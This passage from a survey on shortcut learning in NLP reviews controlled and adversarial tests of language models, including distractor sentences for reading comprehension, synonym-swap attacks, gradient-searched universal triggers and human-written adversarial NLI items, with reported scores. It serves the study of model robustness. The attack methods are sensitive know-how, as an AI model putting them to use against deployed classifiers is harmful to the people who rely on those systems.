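The same procedure produced the training and test pairs in PAWS, so some of the improvement may come from new regularities in those pairs. When DIIN was trained on QQP alone, its area under the curve on the Wikipedia pairs was 46.0%, close to the 44% expected from a random ranking. Adding the Quora part of PAWS to the training data raised this to 70.5%, compared with 92.9% when the added pairs came from Wikipedia. What DIIN learned from the Quora pairs therefore carried over only partly to Wikipedia text.

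### Claims that give away the verdict

The fact-checking dataset FEVER pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone. Its accuracy was 61.7%, compared with a majority baseline of 33.3%. That was within about eight points of NSMN, a leading system that also used the evidence. Stronger models gain more from the evidence. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa scored 61.5% with claims alone and 88.9% with evidence.

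FEVER's annotators made false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims, and "yet to", "refused to" and "failed to" are even more predictive. A classifier that sees only the claim can use these phrases to predict the label, but it could also succeed by knowing the facts. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained another claim-only classifier with and without pretrained word vectors, which carry some knowledge of the world. It scored 57.3% with them and 54.1% without, so this knowledge probably isn't the main reason such classifiers succeed.

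They then built a symmetric test set. For each original claim and its evidence, they wrote a new claim and new evidence that state a contrary fact, and paired each claim with each piece of evidence, making four pairs. The table shows one case, with the evidence shortened.

| Claim | Evidence: he studied at Plato's Academy in Athens | Evidence: he never visited Athens |
|---|---|---|
| "Aristotle spent time in Athens" | Supported | Refuted |
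| "Aristotle did not visit Athens" | Refuted | Supported |

A model that is given only the claim "Aristotle did not visit Athens" must give the same answer in both columns, so it can be right in only one. The same holds for every claim, so no rule based on the claim alone can score above 50%. Knowledge of Aristotle's life doesn't help either, because the correct answer depends on the evidence provided, even when that evidence is false.

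The full set has 956 pairs, built from 239 originals. Two people labelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time. NSMN's accuracy fell from 81.8% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims to 58.7% on the full set, BERT's from 86.2% to 58.3%, and ESIM's from 80.8% to 55.9%. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports a similar drop for BERT, from 85.6% to 55.1%.

If NSMN had relied only on the claims, it would probably have scored at most 33% on this test, not 50%. Schuster and colleagues appear to report accuracy only on the newly generated pairs, which are three of the four cells, and they had chosen originals that NSMN got right. Using the claims alone, it would have been wrong whenever an original claim came with new evidence, and right on at most one of the two pairs with the new claim. It scored 58.7%, so it must have used the evidence in many cases, though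 far less reliably than its FEVER score suggests.

A later dataset, VitaminC, uses changes to Wikipedia over time to make similar comparisons. According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), it includes pairs of similarly worded evidence, one supporting a claim and the other contradicting it. The review advises against testing a fact-checking system on FEVER alone.

### The missing step in an argument

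Each item in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT) contains a claim, a reason and two possible warrants. A warrant is an unstated assumption that connects the reason to the claim. In one example, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the alternative is that they all do.

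Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained BERT on the argument reasoning comprehension task 20 times. Its best run scored 77.0%, close to the 79.8% average for untrained people, while trained people scored 90.9%. The median run scored 71.2%, and BERT failed to learn the task in five runs, probably because there were only 1,210 training examples.

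One cue was the word "not". When only one of the two warrants contained it, that warrant was correct 61% of the time in the whole dataset but only 52% of the time in the test set. A program that followed this cue and otherwise guessed would score about 52% on the test set, so "not" cannot account for BERT's accuracy by itself. Other cues included common words such as "is" and "are". A BERT model that saw only the two warrants reached 71.2% in its best run.

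Niven and Kao account for the remaining six points by adding two gains. The best run scored four points higher with the reason added to the warrants, and two points higher with the claim added instead. This is weak evidence that cues explain all of the model's performance, because it compares the best of many runs, and the median fell when either part was added.

Their mirrored test set gives much better evidence. In ARCT, the alternative warrant makes the reason support the opposite claim, so the researchers added a copy of each example with the claim negated and the other warrant marked correct. If the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is now right once and wrong once, so a model can't pick the correct one from its wording alone. BERT, trained on the original arguments, scored 53.3% at best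 on the mirrored set, with a median of 50.5%.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". This seems fair for BERT trained on these 1,210 arguments, but it is little evidence of what BERT could learn from better data. Niven and Kao did not test people on the mirrored set. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset, reports that its models did no better than random guessing when trained on mirrored data.

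### Replacing one word

*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) keeps the sentence structure and changes the words, the reverse of HANS. Each hypothesis is a premise from SNLI's training set with one word or short phrase replaced. "The man is holding a saxophone" contradicts "The man is holding an electric guitar", while "A little girl is very sad" entails "A little girl is very unhappy". Every replacement word also occurs in SNLI's training data. In the contradictions, the premise and hypothesis share nearly all their words, so a model that relies on word overlap will wrongly answer "entailment".

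Three models trained on SNLI scored between 84.7% and 87.9% on its test set and between 51.9% and 65.6% on the new test set. *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (2018) reports scores of 65.1% and 65.6% for two others. People's estimated accuracy was higher on the new pairs (94.1%) than on SNLI (87.7%).

Of the 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions, so always answering "contradiction" would score 87%, higher than any of the models did. The scores by category are more informative. ESIM got 99.7% of the synonym pairs right but only 21.0% of the contradictions between ordinal numbers, such as "fifth" and "16th". This fits a tendency to predict "entailment" when the sentences share most of their words.

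But the models also lacked knowledge of particular words. ESIM got 40.2% of the contradictions right when no contradiction in its training data had the same two words, 70.6% when one to four did, and 98.5% when at least 100 did. KIM, a version of ESIM that also uses a dictionary-like database of word relations, scored 83.5% after training on SNLI. This extra knowledge should not have helped so much if the bias in SNLI were the whole problem. The results suggest that models fall back on word overlap when they don't know how two words are related.

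### Adding words that change nothing

A statement that is always true, or tautology, can be added to either sentence of an NLI pair without changing the label. If a premise entails "The country's history has been turbulent", it also entails "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true". Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, used this to make three tests from MNLI's development data:

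- In the overlap test, they added "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which lowers its word overlap with the premise.
- In the negation test, they added "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, which introduces "not".
- In the length test, they added "and true is true" five times to the premise.

The most robust of the six models tested scored 73.7% on the original matched data, 58.3% on the overlap test, 52.4% on the negation test and 63.7% on the length test. Annotators agreed with the intended label for 91% of the overlap items and 85% of the length items, about the same as for ordinary MNLI pairs.

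The additional errors on the negation test were "neutral" answers, whereas models that took "not" as a sign of contradiction should have answered "contradiction" more often. Naik and colleagues think the other new words lowered the word overlap, which mattered more than "not". The drop on the test is therefore real, but it isn't evidence that the models relied on "not", the cue the test was meant to expose. It looks more like the reverse bias that Rajaee and colleagues later found in pairs with few shared words.

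Retraining a simple neural network with the added phrase "and false is not true" taught it to ignore only that phrase. Its score on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, but was only 49.0% when the phrase was "green is not red".

### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020) proposes a method that works for many tasks. Experts, ideally those who built the dataset, take an item from the test set and make small edits that usually change the correct answer. For example, in "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of the two events. The edits should leave any surface cues in place, so a model that relies on them will give its old answer, which is now wrong.

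The edited versions of an item form its contrast set. Besides average accuracy, the researchers report consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right:

consistency = (1/S) Σ 1[every answer in set s is correct],

where the sum runs over all S sets, and the term in brackets counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose each set has one original and one edited item with the opposite label. A model that never notices the edit gets exactly one right in each set, for an accuracy of 50% and a consistency of 0. A model that gets both right in half the sets and both wrong in the other half has the same accuracy but a consistency of 50%.

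The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. The performance metric varies between rows, so the rows are not comparable. Human scores are available for four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Original | Edited | Consistency | People, original / edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Judge a film review | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 / 93.9 |
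| PERSPECTRUM | Decide if a statement is for or against a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 / 90.3 |
| Quoref | Answer questions that require tracking who is who | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 / 88.4 |
| ROPES | Apply facts from a passage to a situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 / 73.0 |
| DROP | Answer questions using numbers in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | – |
| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | – |
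| NLVR2 | Check a sentence against two photos | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | – |
| MATRES | Put two events in order | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 | – |
| MC-TACO | Judge the usual time or frequency of events | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | – |
| UD English | Decide which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | – |

The last row shows the clearest sign that the model followed a fixed rule. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", "with local US commanders" attaches to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", "with great urgency" attaches to "demanded". Although there are only two plausible answers, the model got both versions right just 17.3% of the time. It seems to have preferred one attachment for a given verb, noun and preposition, regardless of the words that followed.

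The people tested were researchers on the project, who answered items that others had written. Their scores make it unlikely that difficulty explains most of the models' losses. On Quoref, though, people's scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so difficulty may explain part of the model's drop.

### How the choice of edits affects the score

A model's score on a contrast set depends on which edits the experts make. On DROP, the model's F1 was 67.5 on questions with an added reasoning step and 47.3 on those where the researchers had changed the order of events. The same model would score about 57 on an equal mix of the two and about 51 on a mix with four times as many reorderings as added steps. Gardner and colleagues recommend recording the type of each edit so that researchers can report a score for each type.

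Some edits also remove the cue they should leave in place. In one film review, the researchers changed "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection" to "creates a deep connection". A model that only counts positive and negative words could classify both versions correctly, so BERT's fairly high consistency on IMDb is weak evidence that it understands how the words combine.

Gardner and colleagues advise against choosing edits by whether they fool a model, because the test would then reflect that model's particular weaknesses. This may have happened with the stress tests, which Naik and colleagues based on one model's errors. That model scored highest of the six on the original MNLI data but lowest on the overlap and negation tests. It may really be weak in these areas, but the ranking might have been different if the tests had been based on another model's errors.

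Experts writing a contrast set can miss a cue, and no set of edits covers every way an item could change. A model that scores well on the set may therefore still fail on other edits.

### Large language models on these tests

All the model scores above come from papers from 2020 or earlier, and some of the models are from 2016 or 2017. Brief searches found no results for LLMs from 2025 or 2026 on PAWS, the symmetric FEVER set, the mirrored arguments or the contrast sets. The searches did not cover the NLI tests by Glockner and Naik. As with HANS, a current model could score high partly because its training data included test items.

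In fact checking, as with the BioASQ questions, an LLM may be able to answer correctly without the evidence. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, asked Llama 3.1 to check claims without giving it any evidence. It answered "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half of them and gave a verdict on the rest from what it had learned in training. Such knowledge would not help on the full symmetric set, where each claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it.

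## Adversarial examples written by programs and by people

An adversarial search looks for any input that makes a model fail, whereas a controlled test targets one shortcut. After an adversarial search finds a failure, researchers still have to work out whether a surface cue in the training data caused it.

### A misleading sentence in the passage

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) appended to SQuAD passages a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. Their main method, AddSent, has four steps, shown here for the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

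1. A program changes important words in the question. "ABC" becomes "NBC", and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It picks a fake answer of roughly the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. It turns the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowd workers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that conflicts with the correct answer.

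This gives up to five versions of the sentence. AddSent tries them all on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer, while AddOneSent picks one at random. A third method, AddAny, builds a string of ten words without regard to grammar. For each position, it tries common words and words from the question, and keeps the one that most reduces the model's expected score. AddCommon works the same way but uses only common words.

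The table gives average F1 on 1,000 questions. F1 here measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer.

| Method | Models tested | Models, before | Models, after | People, before | People, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | 16 | 75.4 | 36.4 | 92.6 | 79.5 |
| AddOneSent | 16 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 92.6 | 89.2 |
| AddAny | 4 | 75.7 | 6.7 | – | – |
| AddCommon | 4 | 75.7 | 46.1 | – | – |

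People lost 13.1 points on AddSent, mostly because it counts the worst of up to five attempts and people make occasional mistakes even on unchanged passages. On AddOneSent, which gives a fairer comparison, they lost only 3.4 points.

The models' errors are closely consistent with word matching. When any of the four main models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one under AddSent, it took the new answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. The models also did better when the original passage matched the question's wording more closely. For one model, 41.5% of the questions it still got right shared a four-word sequence with the passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. The models also failed less often on short questions, probably because changing one word of a short question leaves the added sentence with few words in common with it.

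Word matching doesn't explain everything, however. AddCommon does not deliberately use words from the question, yet it lowered the four models' scores by about 30 points.

Jia and Liang then retrained one model with AddSent-style sentences in its training passages. Its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they put the added sentence at the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original model. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) explains why the model learned to ignore the last sentence. The distractor always came last in the new training passages, so a sentence's position helped predict whether it contained the answer. Inserting the distractors at random positions removes this cue.

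### Swapping words for synonyms

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, replaced words with near-synonyms. Their program, TextFooler, needs only the model's answers and confidence scores. It first deletes each word in turn to see how much the model relies on it. As long as the answer stays the same, the importance of a word w in a text X with label y is

I(w) = p(y | X) − p(y | X without w).

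TextFooler starts with the most important word and tries up to 50 replacements with similar meanings, according to a set of word vectors. It keeps only those that are the same part of speech and leave the whole sentence similar, by another automatic measure. It stops when the model's answer changes. In one example, the premise describes a child with wet hair holding a beach ball. Replacing the hypothesis "The child is at the beach" with "The youngster is at the shore" changed the model's answer.

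TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 89.4% to 4.0% by changing 18.5% of the words on average. When it chose the words at random instead of by importance, accuracy fell only to 59.2%. BERT's answers therefore depend heavily on a few words. This is not necessarily a fault, because a few words often decide the label of an eight-word hypothesis.

To check the examples, Jin and colleagues had people label 100 original SNLI sentences and their altered versions. The two labels agreed 85% of the time. Some substitutions were clearly bad, such as "A man with headphones is motorcycle" for "A man with headphones is biking". Others were fluent but changed the label. If the premise mentions a kid, replacing "kid" with "girl" in the hypothesis turns an entailment into a neutral pair.

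Morris, Lifland and colleagues argue in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) that such errors are common. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that a change preserved the meaning. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, where 4 means "agree". In a film review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A model that calls the altered review negative has arguably made no mistake. In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original.

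They then required the new words and sentences to be much more similar to the old ones, and rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. The table shows how often each version of the attack succeeded against BERT.

| Dataset | Original TextFooler | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| MR (film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
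| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |

If a model has 90% accuracy, an attack with a 94.5% success rate reduces it to about 5%, while an attack with a 7.2% success rate reduces it to about 84%. On this evidence, BERT is much less brittle than the original result suggests.

But the stricter rates may be too low. When Morris and colleagues dropped only the stricter rule for word similarity, the success rate on SNLI rose to 69.8%. Dropping only the grammar check raised it to 9.0%. The result therefore depends mostly on which words count as synonyms, and a strict threshold will exclude some good ones. People rated meaning for the three review datasets but not for SNLI or MNLI, where small differences in meaning matter more.

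Neither set of results shows that dataset bias causes the failures. A model may fail on a substituted word because it rarely saw that word in training, much as ESIM failed on unfamiliar word pairs in Glockner and colleagues' test.

### One word that works on every sentence

The connection with dataset bias is much clearer for triggers, words that push a model towards a chosen answer whatever text they are added to. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for the trigger t that minimises

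E_x [ ℓ(f(t; x), y*) ],

the model's average loss over inputs x when t comes first and y* is the answer the attacker wants. The search starts with a neutral word such as "the". It uses the gradient, which estimates how the loss would change if the word changed, to pick a better replacement, and then repeats the process on new batches of examples.

For SNLI, the attack adds a single word before the hypothesis, so "There are animals outdoors" becomes "championship There are animals outdoors". The search for such words used two models, ESIM and DA. The table also includes a version of DA with different word vectors (ELMo), which was not used in the search.

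| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Entailment | "nobody" | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Entailment | "championship" | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Neutral | none | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Neutral | "sleeping" | 6.1% | 15.8% | 28.9% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Contradiction | "joyously" | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

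The triggers closely match SNLI's label cues. "Nobody", for example, has the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in the dataset. Wallace and colleagues also used words with high PMI for contradiction as triggers, without any search. DA's accuracy on entailed pairs fell to 2.3% with "no" and 1.5% with "tv". This is better evidence than the match alone, because the label statistics predicted which words would work.

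Triggers were less effective on contradiction examples. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models tend to predict entailment when the premise and hypothesis share many words. A fixed trigger can't exploit this tendency because it adds the same word to every hypothesis, and that word will rarely occur in the premise.

Two later works support the link with the training data. *MINIMAL* (2021) reports that triggers built from hypotheses alone worked as well on SNLI as triggers built from both premises and hypotheses. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022) tests a classifier that detects unfair clauses in terms of service. Words chosen from the training data's label statistics were also successful triggers, although less successful than those found by searching the model.

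There are two reasons for caution. First, adding "no" or "nobody" may change the meaning of the hypothesis, so a switch to "contradiction" is not clearly wrong. This objection applies less to "tv" and "championship". Second, *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) includes random words as a baseline, and some of them were almost as effective as the triggers. "Sisters" reduced accuracy on one group of SNLI pairs from 91.0% to 0.6%, and "zombie" reduced it to 0.2%. Such words may be cues for contradiction, but they also introduce something the premise doesn't mention, which could be enough to rule out entailment whatever the label statistics. Comparing strong cues with equally common words that have no association with the label would help separate these explanations.

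On SQuAD, by contrast, simple word associations explain little of the attacks' success. Wallace and colleagues searched for short strings that would make a model give a fixed answer, such as "new york" for every "where" question. The best string for "where" questions succeeded 46.7% of the time on the model used in the search. When they instead built strings from words that often occur near answers of the right type, the best were only slightly more successful than the fixed answer alone.

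The type of answer mattered more. When the researchers cut each question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where". The model tended to choose a phrase that looked like a place or a date in a suitable setting, without checking it against the rest of the question. This shortcut involves both the question and the passage, so a list of predictive words would miss it.

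### People writing against a model

People can find weaknesses that no program is designed to look for. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the ANLI dataset by giving each writer a passage and a label and asking for a hypothesis that the model would get wrong. Writers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds.

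One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The hypothesis "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field" follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral".

Each round used a model that had learned from the previous ones:

- In round 1, writers worked against BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI. The passages came from Wikipedia.
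- In round 2, they worked against several copies of RoBERTa, trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and the round 1 data. The passages again came from Wikipedia.
- In round 3, the RoBERTa models also had the round 2 data, and the passages included news, fiction, speech and instructions.

Errors became harder to find after round 1. Writers needed 3.4 tries on average to find one in that round and 6.4 in each later round. In round 1, the model's label differed from the writer's on 29.7% of examples, but other workers confirmed that the model was wrong on only 18.3% of all examples. In round 2, the figures were 16.6% and 8.1%. The test sets contain only confirmed errors.

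*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used a similar method for question answering. Writers produced 12,000 questions against each of three models trained on SQuAD: BiDAF (an older neural network), BERT and RoBERTa. For example, a writer might ask "Which force brings rain down?" instead of "What causes precipitation to fall?" Writers beat BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%.

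The longest run of words shared by question and passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.0 in the questions written against RoBERTa. This suggests that writers succeeded partly by avoiding the passage's wording, although the instructions had also advised this. The questions written against RoBERTa were also harder for people, who scored an F1 of 73.7 on them and 78.5 on those written against BiDAF, even after the researchers had removed questions that none of three other people could answer.

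### Hard for one model or for all

A model scores zero on a test set made entirely of its own errors, however rare those errors are. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, adds that the same procedure could produce a set on which a careful person scores zero, because people often disagree about labels for good reasons. Bowman, who led the work on SNLI, concludes that absolute scores on such sets are meaningless as measures of ability.

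ANLI shows how much this selection matters. An asterisk marks the model that writers tried to fool in that round. The RoBERTa models do not score exactly zero because each round used several copies of the model.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0%* | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI, round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
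| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3%* | 22.0% |
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI, rounds 1–2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1–2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4%* |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, all rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

On round 1, RoBERTa scored 47.6% and BERT scored zero with the same training data. Much of BERT's failure is due to selection, because BERT was used to choose the items. But the items were also hard for RoBERTa, which had no part in choosing them and scored 90.8% on MNLI. In rounds 2 and 3, RoBERTa usually did worse than BERT, although it is the stronger model on ordinary data. BERT was still close to chance (33%), so these items were hard for both models, especially RoBERTa.

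Writing examples to fool a model also removes old cues more reliably than it prevents new ones. A hypothesis-only version of RoBERTa, trained on SNLI and MNLI, scored between 29.4% and 33.1% on ANLI's three rounds, no better than chance. With ANLI and FEVER added to its training data, it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%, so ANLI's hypotheses contain cues of their own. On rounds 2 and 3, its scores are within three points of those of the full model, which also receives the passage.

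### Telling dataset bias from other causes

A model that fails on adversarial examples does not necessarily rely on superficial patterns, even if Du and colleagues are right that relying on them inevitably makes a model vulnerable. Nie and colleagues had an expert classify 500 items from each round of ANLI by the kinds of inference they require. In round 1, 38% involved numbers or quantities, often dates and ages, and more than half the items in every round required outside knowledge or additional facts. A model that could not reason about numbers or lacked the necessary knowledge would fail on such items even if its training data had no surface cues.

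Researchers can distinguish the causes by predicting the failure from the dataset before looking at the model, as Wallace and colleagues did with high-PMI words. They can also test the same examples on different models trained on the same data. If the cause is a cue in the data, an example that makes one model fail should usually make the others fail too.

AddSent and AddAny expose different problems when examples aimed at one model are tried on another. Match-LSTM, a SQuAD model, had an F1 of 71.4 on unchanged passages. AddSent examples aimed at one BiDAF model, also trained on SQuAD, reduced that model's F1 to 34.3 and Match-LSTM's to 32.7. AddAny strings aimed at the same BiDAF model reduced its F1 to 4.8 but Match-LSTM's only to 58.4, so AddAny mostly found weaknesses of individual models. TextFooler's results are mixed, with ESIM correctly labelling 54.6% of the SNLI examples that had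 fooled BERT.

Several models can fail on the same example without relying on a cue in the dataset. They may all lack the knowledge it requires, or the example may have the wrong label, in which case correct answers are marked wrong.

The most direct test is to change the training data and see whether the failure goes away. Bartolo and colleagues took questions that RoBERTa could not answer after training on SQuAD. RoBERTa's F1 on these questions was 39.9 after training on questions written to fool BiDAF, and 41.0 after training on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself. Many of the failures therefore came from what the model had learned from SQuAD, not from a fixed limit on what it could learn. Some of the gain may come from retraining alone, since a retrained model will not make exactly the same errors. A gain on one kind of example may also depend on a new shortcut, as it did for Jia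 and Liang's retrained model, so researchers also need to test variants unlike the new training data.

### Old failures and current models

Bowman also objects that researchers cite the failures of old models as if they applied to new ones. The main example is Jia and Liang's paper, which tested models that predate BERT. The table gives the F1 scores that Bowman collected for later models.

| Model | Year | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
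|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

In two years, systems went from 61 points short of a perfect score on AddSent to 31 points short, but papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Bowman also looked at ten papers analysing pretrained models, all from a 2021 conference. None of them examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. A reader of such papers could easily end up comparing the successes of new systems with the failures of old ones.

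The ANLI scores of recent LLMs largely support Bowman. In 2019, RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored about 60 points lower on ANLI than on MNLI. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight LLMs on undamaged text in 2026, the gap was only 14 points for Qwen3.8-27B and 10 for GPT-4o. Grok 4.7 did better on ANLI than on MNLI, though on a small sample. Six of the eight also scored higher on ANLI than a RoBERTa model trained on ANLI.

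But the improvement is uneven, and OLMo 3 7B still had a gap of 37 points. Selection may also explain part of the overall improvement, since writers chose the items to defeat BERT and RoBERTa, not these LLMs. A smaller gap does not show that the newer models use no shortcuts, because writers working against them might find other weaknesses.

ANLI also doesn't test whether a model can ignore a misleading addition, whereas Jia and Liang's passages do. A maths problem with an irrelevant detail is a similar test for LLMs. Suppose Ana picks 14 apples, three of them small, and gives away six. She has eight left, but a model that subtracts every number will answer five. The model might make this error because its training problems rarely contain unused numbers, or because it is bad at working out which facts matter. Good ANLI scores don't show that a model avoids this error, so Bowman's point about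 old failures has to be tested separately on such passages and problems.

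## Testing on datasets from other sources

In the most common OOD test, researchers train a model on one dataset and test it on another existing dataset for the same task, so they don't have to create new examples. In their survey, Yang and colleagues distinguish changes in the data, such as new topics and vocabulary, from shortcuts that a model has learned, but a score on another dataset combines the effects of both.

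### From one NLI dataset to another

In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) trained six models on SNLI and on MNLI. They tested each model on both datasets and on SICK, which has 9,840 sentence pairs that a program generated from descriptions of photos and videos. The table shows the models' accuracy.

| Model | SNLI → SNLI | SNLI → MNLI | SNLI → SICK | MNLI → MNLI | MNLI → SNLI | MNLI → SICK |
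|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 86.1% | 55.7% | 54.5% | 73.1% | 63.8% | 54.1% |
| HBMP | 86.6% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 54.1% |
| ESIM | 88.0% | 59.2% | 54.3% | 76.8% | 66.4% | 47.9% |
| KIM | 88.6% | 61.7% | 55.8% | 77.3% | 68.5% | 50.9% |
| ESIM with ELMo | 88.6% | 64.2% | 56.7% | 80.2% | 69.1% | 51.4% |
| BERT | 90.4% | 75.5% | 56.9% | 84.0% | 80.4% | 55.0% |

Accuracy fell in every case, by 24.9 points on average. KIM, whose database of word relations had helped it on Glockner and colleagues' test, did little better than the other models here. BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI together still scored only 59.1% on SICK, compared with 90.6% on SNLI.

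BERT trained on SNLI scored 14.9 points lower on MNLI than on SNLI, while BERT trained on MNLI scored only 3.6 points lower on SNLI than on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis take this as a sign that training on several genres helps. But SNLI is the easier test, which makes the second drop look small. A fairer comparison keeps the test set fixed and changes the training data. On SNLI, BERT scored 90.4% after training on SNLI and 80.4% after training on MNLI, a loss of 10.0 points. On MNLI, the corresponding loss was only 8.5 points. The other five models also lost more on SNLI (19.5 to 22.3 points) than on MNLI (15.6 to 17.6). These losses reflect more than poor generalisation, because a model trained on SNLI also gains from any cues peculiar to SNLI.

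The results for SICK show how much label conventions can matter. Like SNLI, SICK describes everyday scenes, yet BERT trained on SNLI lost 33.5 points on SICK, more than twice its loss on MNLI's government reports and telephone calls. A change of topic is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. In one SICK pair, a child is running over fallen leaves in the first sentence and lying on a gravel road in the second. BERT answered "contradiction", which is right if both sentences describe the same child at the same moment, as SNLI assumes. SICK labels the pair "neutral" because there could be two children.

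Four of the BERT errors that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis print are neutral SICK pairs that BERT labeled as contradictions. SICK itself labels such pairs inconsistently. It pairs a sentence about a cowboy riding a horse with one about a cowgirl riding a horse and marks them neutral, but it marks a blond child on a slide and a dark-haired child on a slide as a contradiction. Other errors are unrelated to labeling conventions. For example, BERT trained on MNLI did not predict entailment between a sentence about a tan dog and one about a dog with a tan coat.

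### Changing only the source of the text

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, avoided most of these complications by collecting new test questions with SQuAD's original procedure. They kept the same instructions, worker qualifications and time per task, and changed only the source of the passages. One test set came from Wikipedia again, and the others came from the New York Times, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They ran more than 100 models from the public SQuAD leaderboard on all four test sets.

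The new Wikipedia set was a check on the leaderboard itself. If S is the old test set, drawn from a distribution D, and S′ is a new one, drawn from D′, then a model's losses on the two differ by

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

A model's score can drop on a new test set because models have been tuned to the original test set for years, because the new data come from a different source, or because of sampling error in the new test set. New Wikipedia questions come from the same source as the original ones, so a large drop on them would point to tuning. Scores fell by only 1.5 F1 points on average, and the best models did not fall behind the trend, so tuning to the test set explains very little.

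Average F1 fell by 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The table shows some of the individual scores.

| | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
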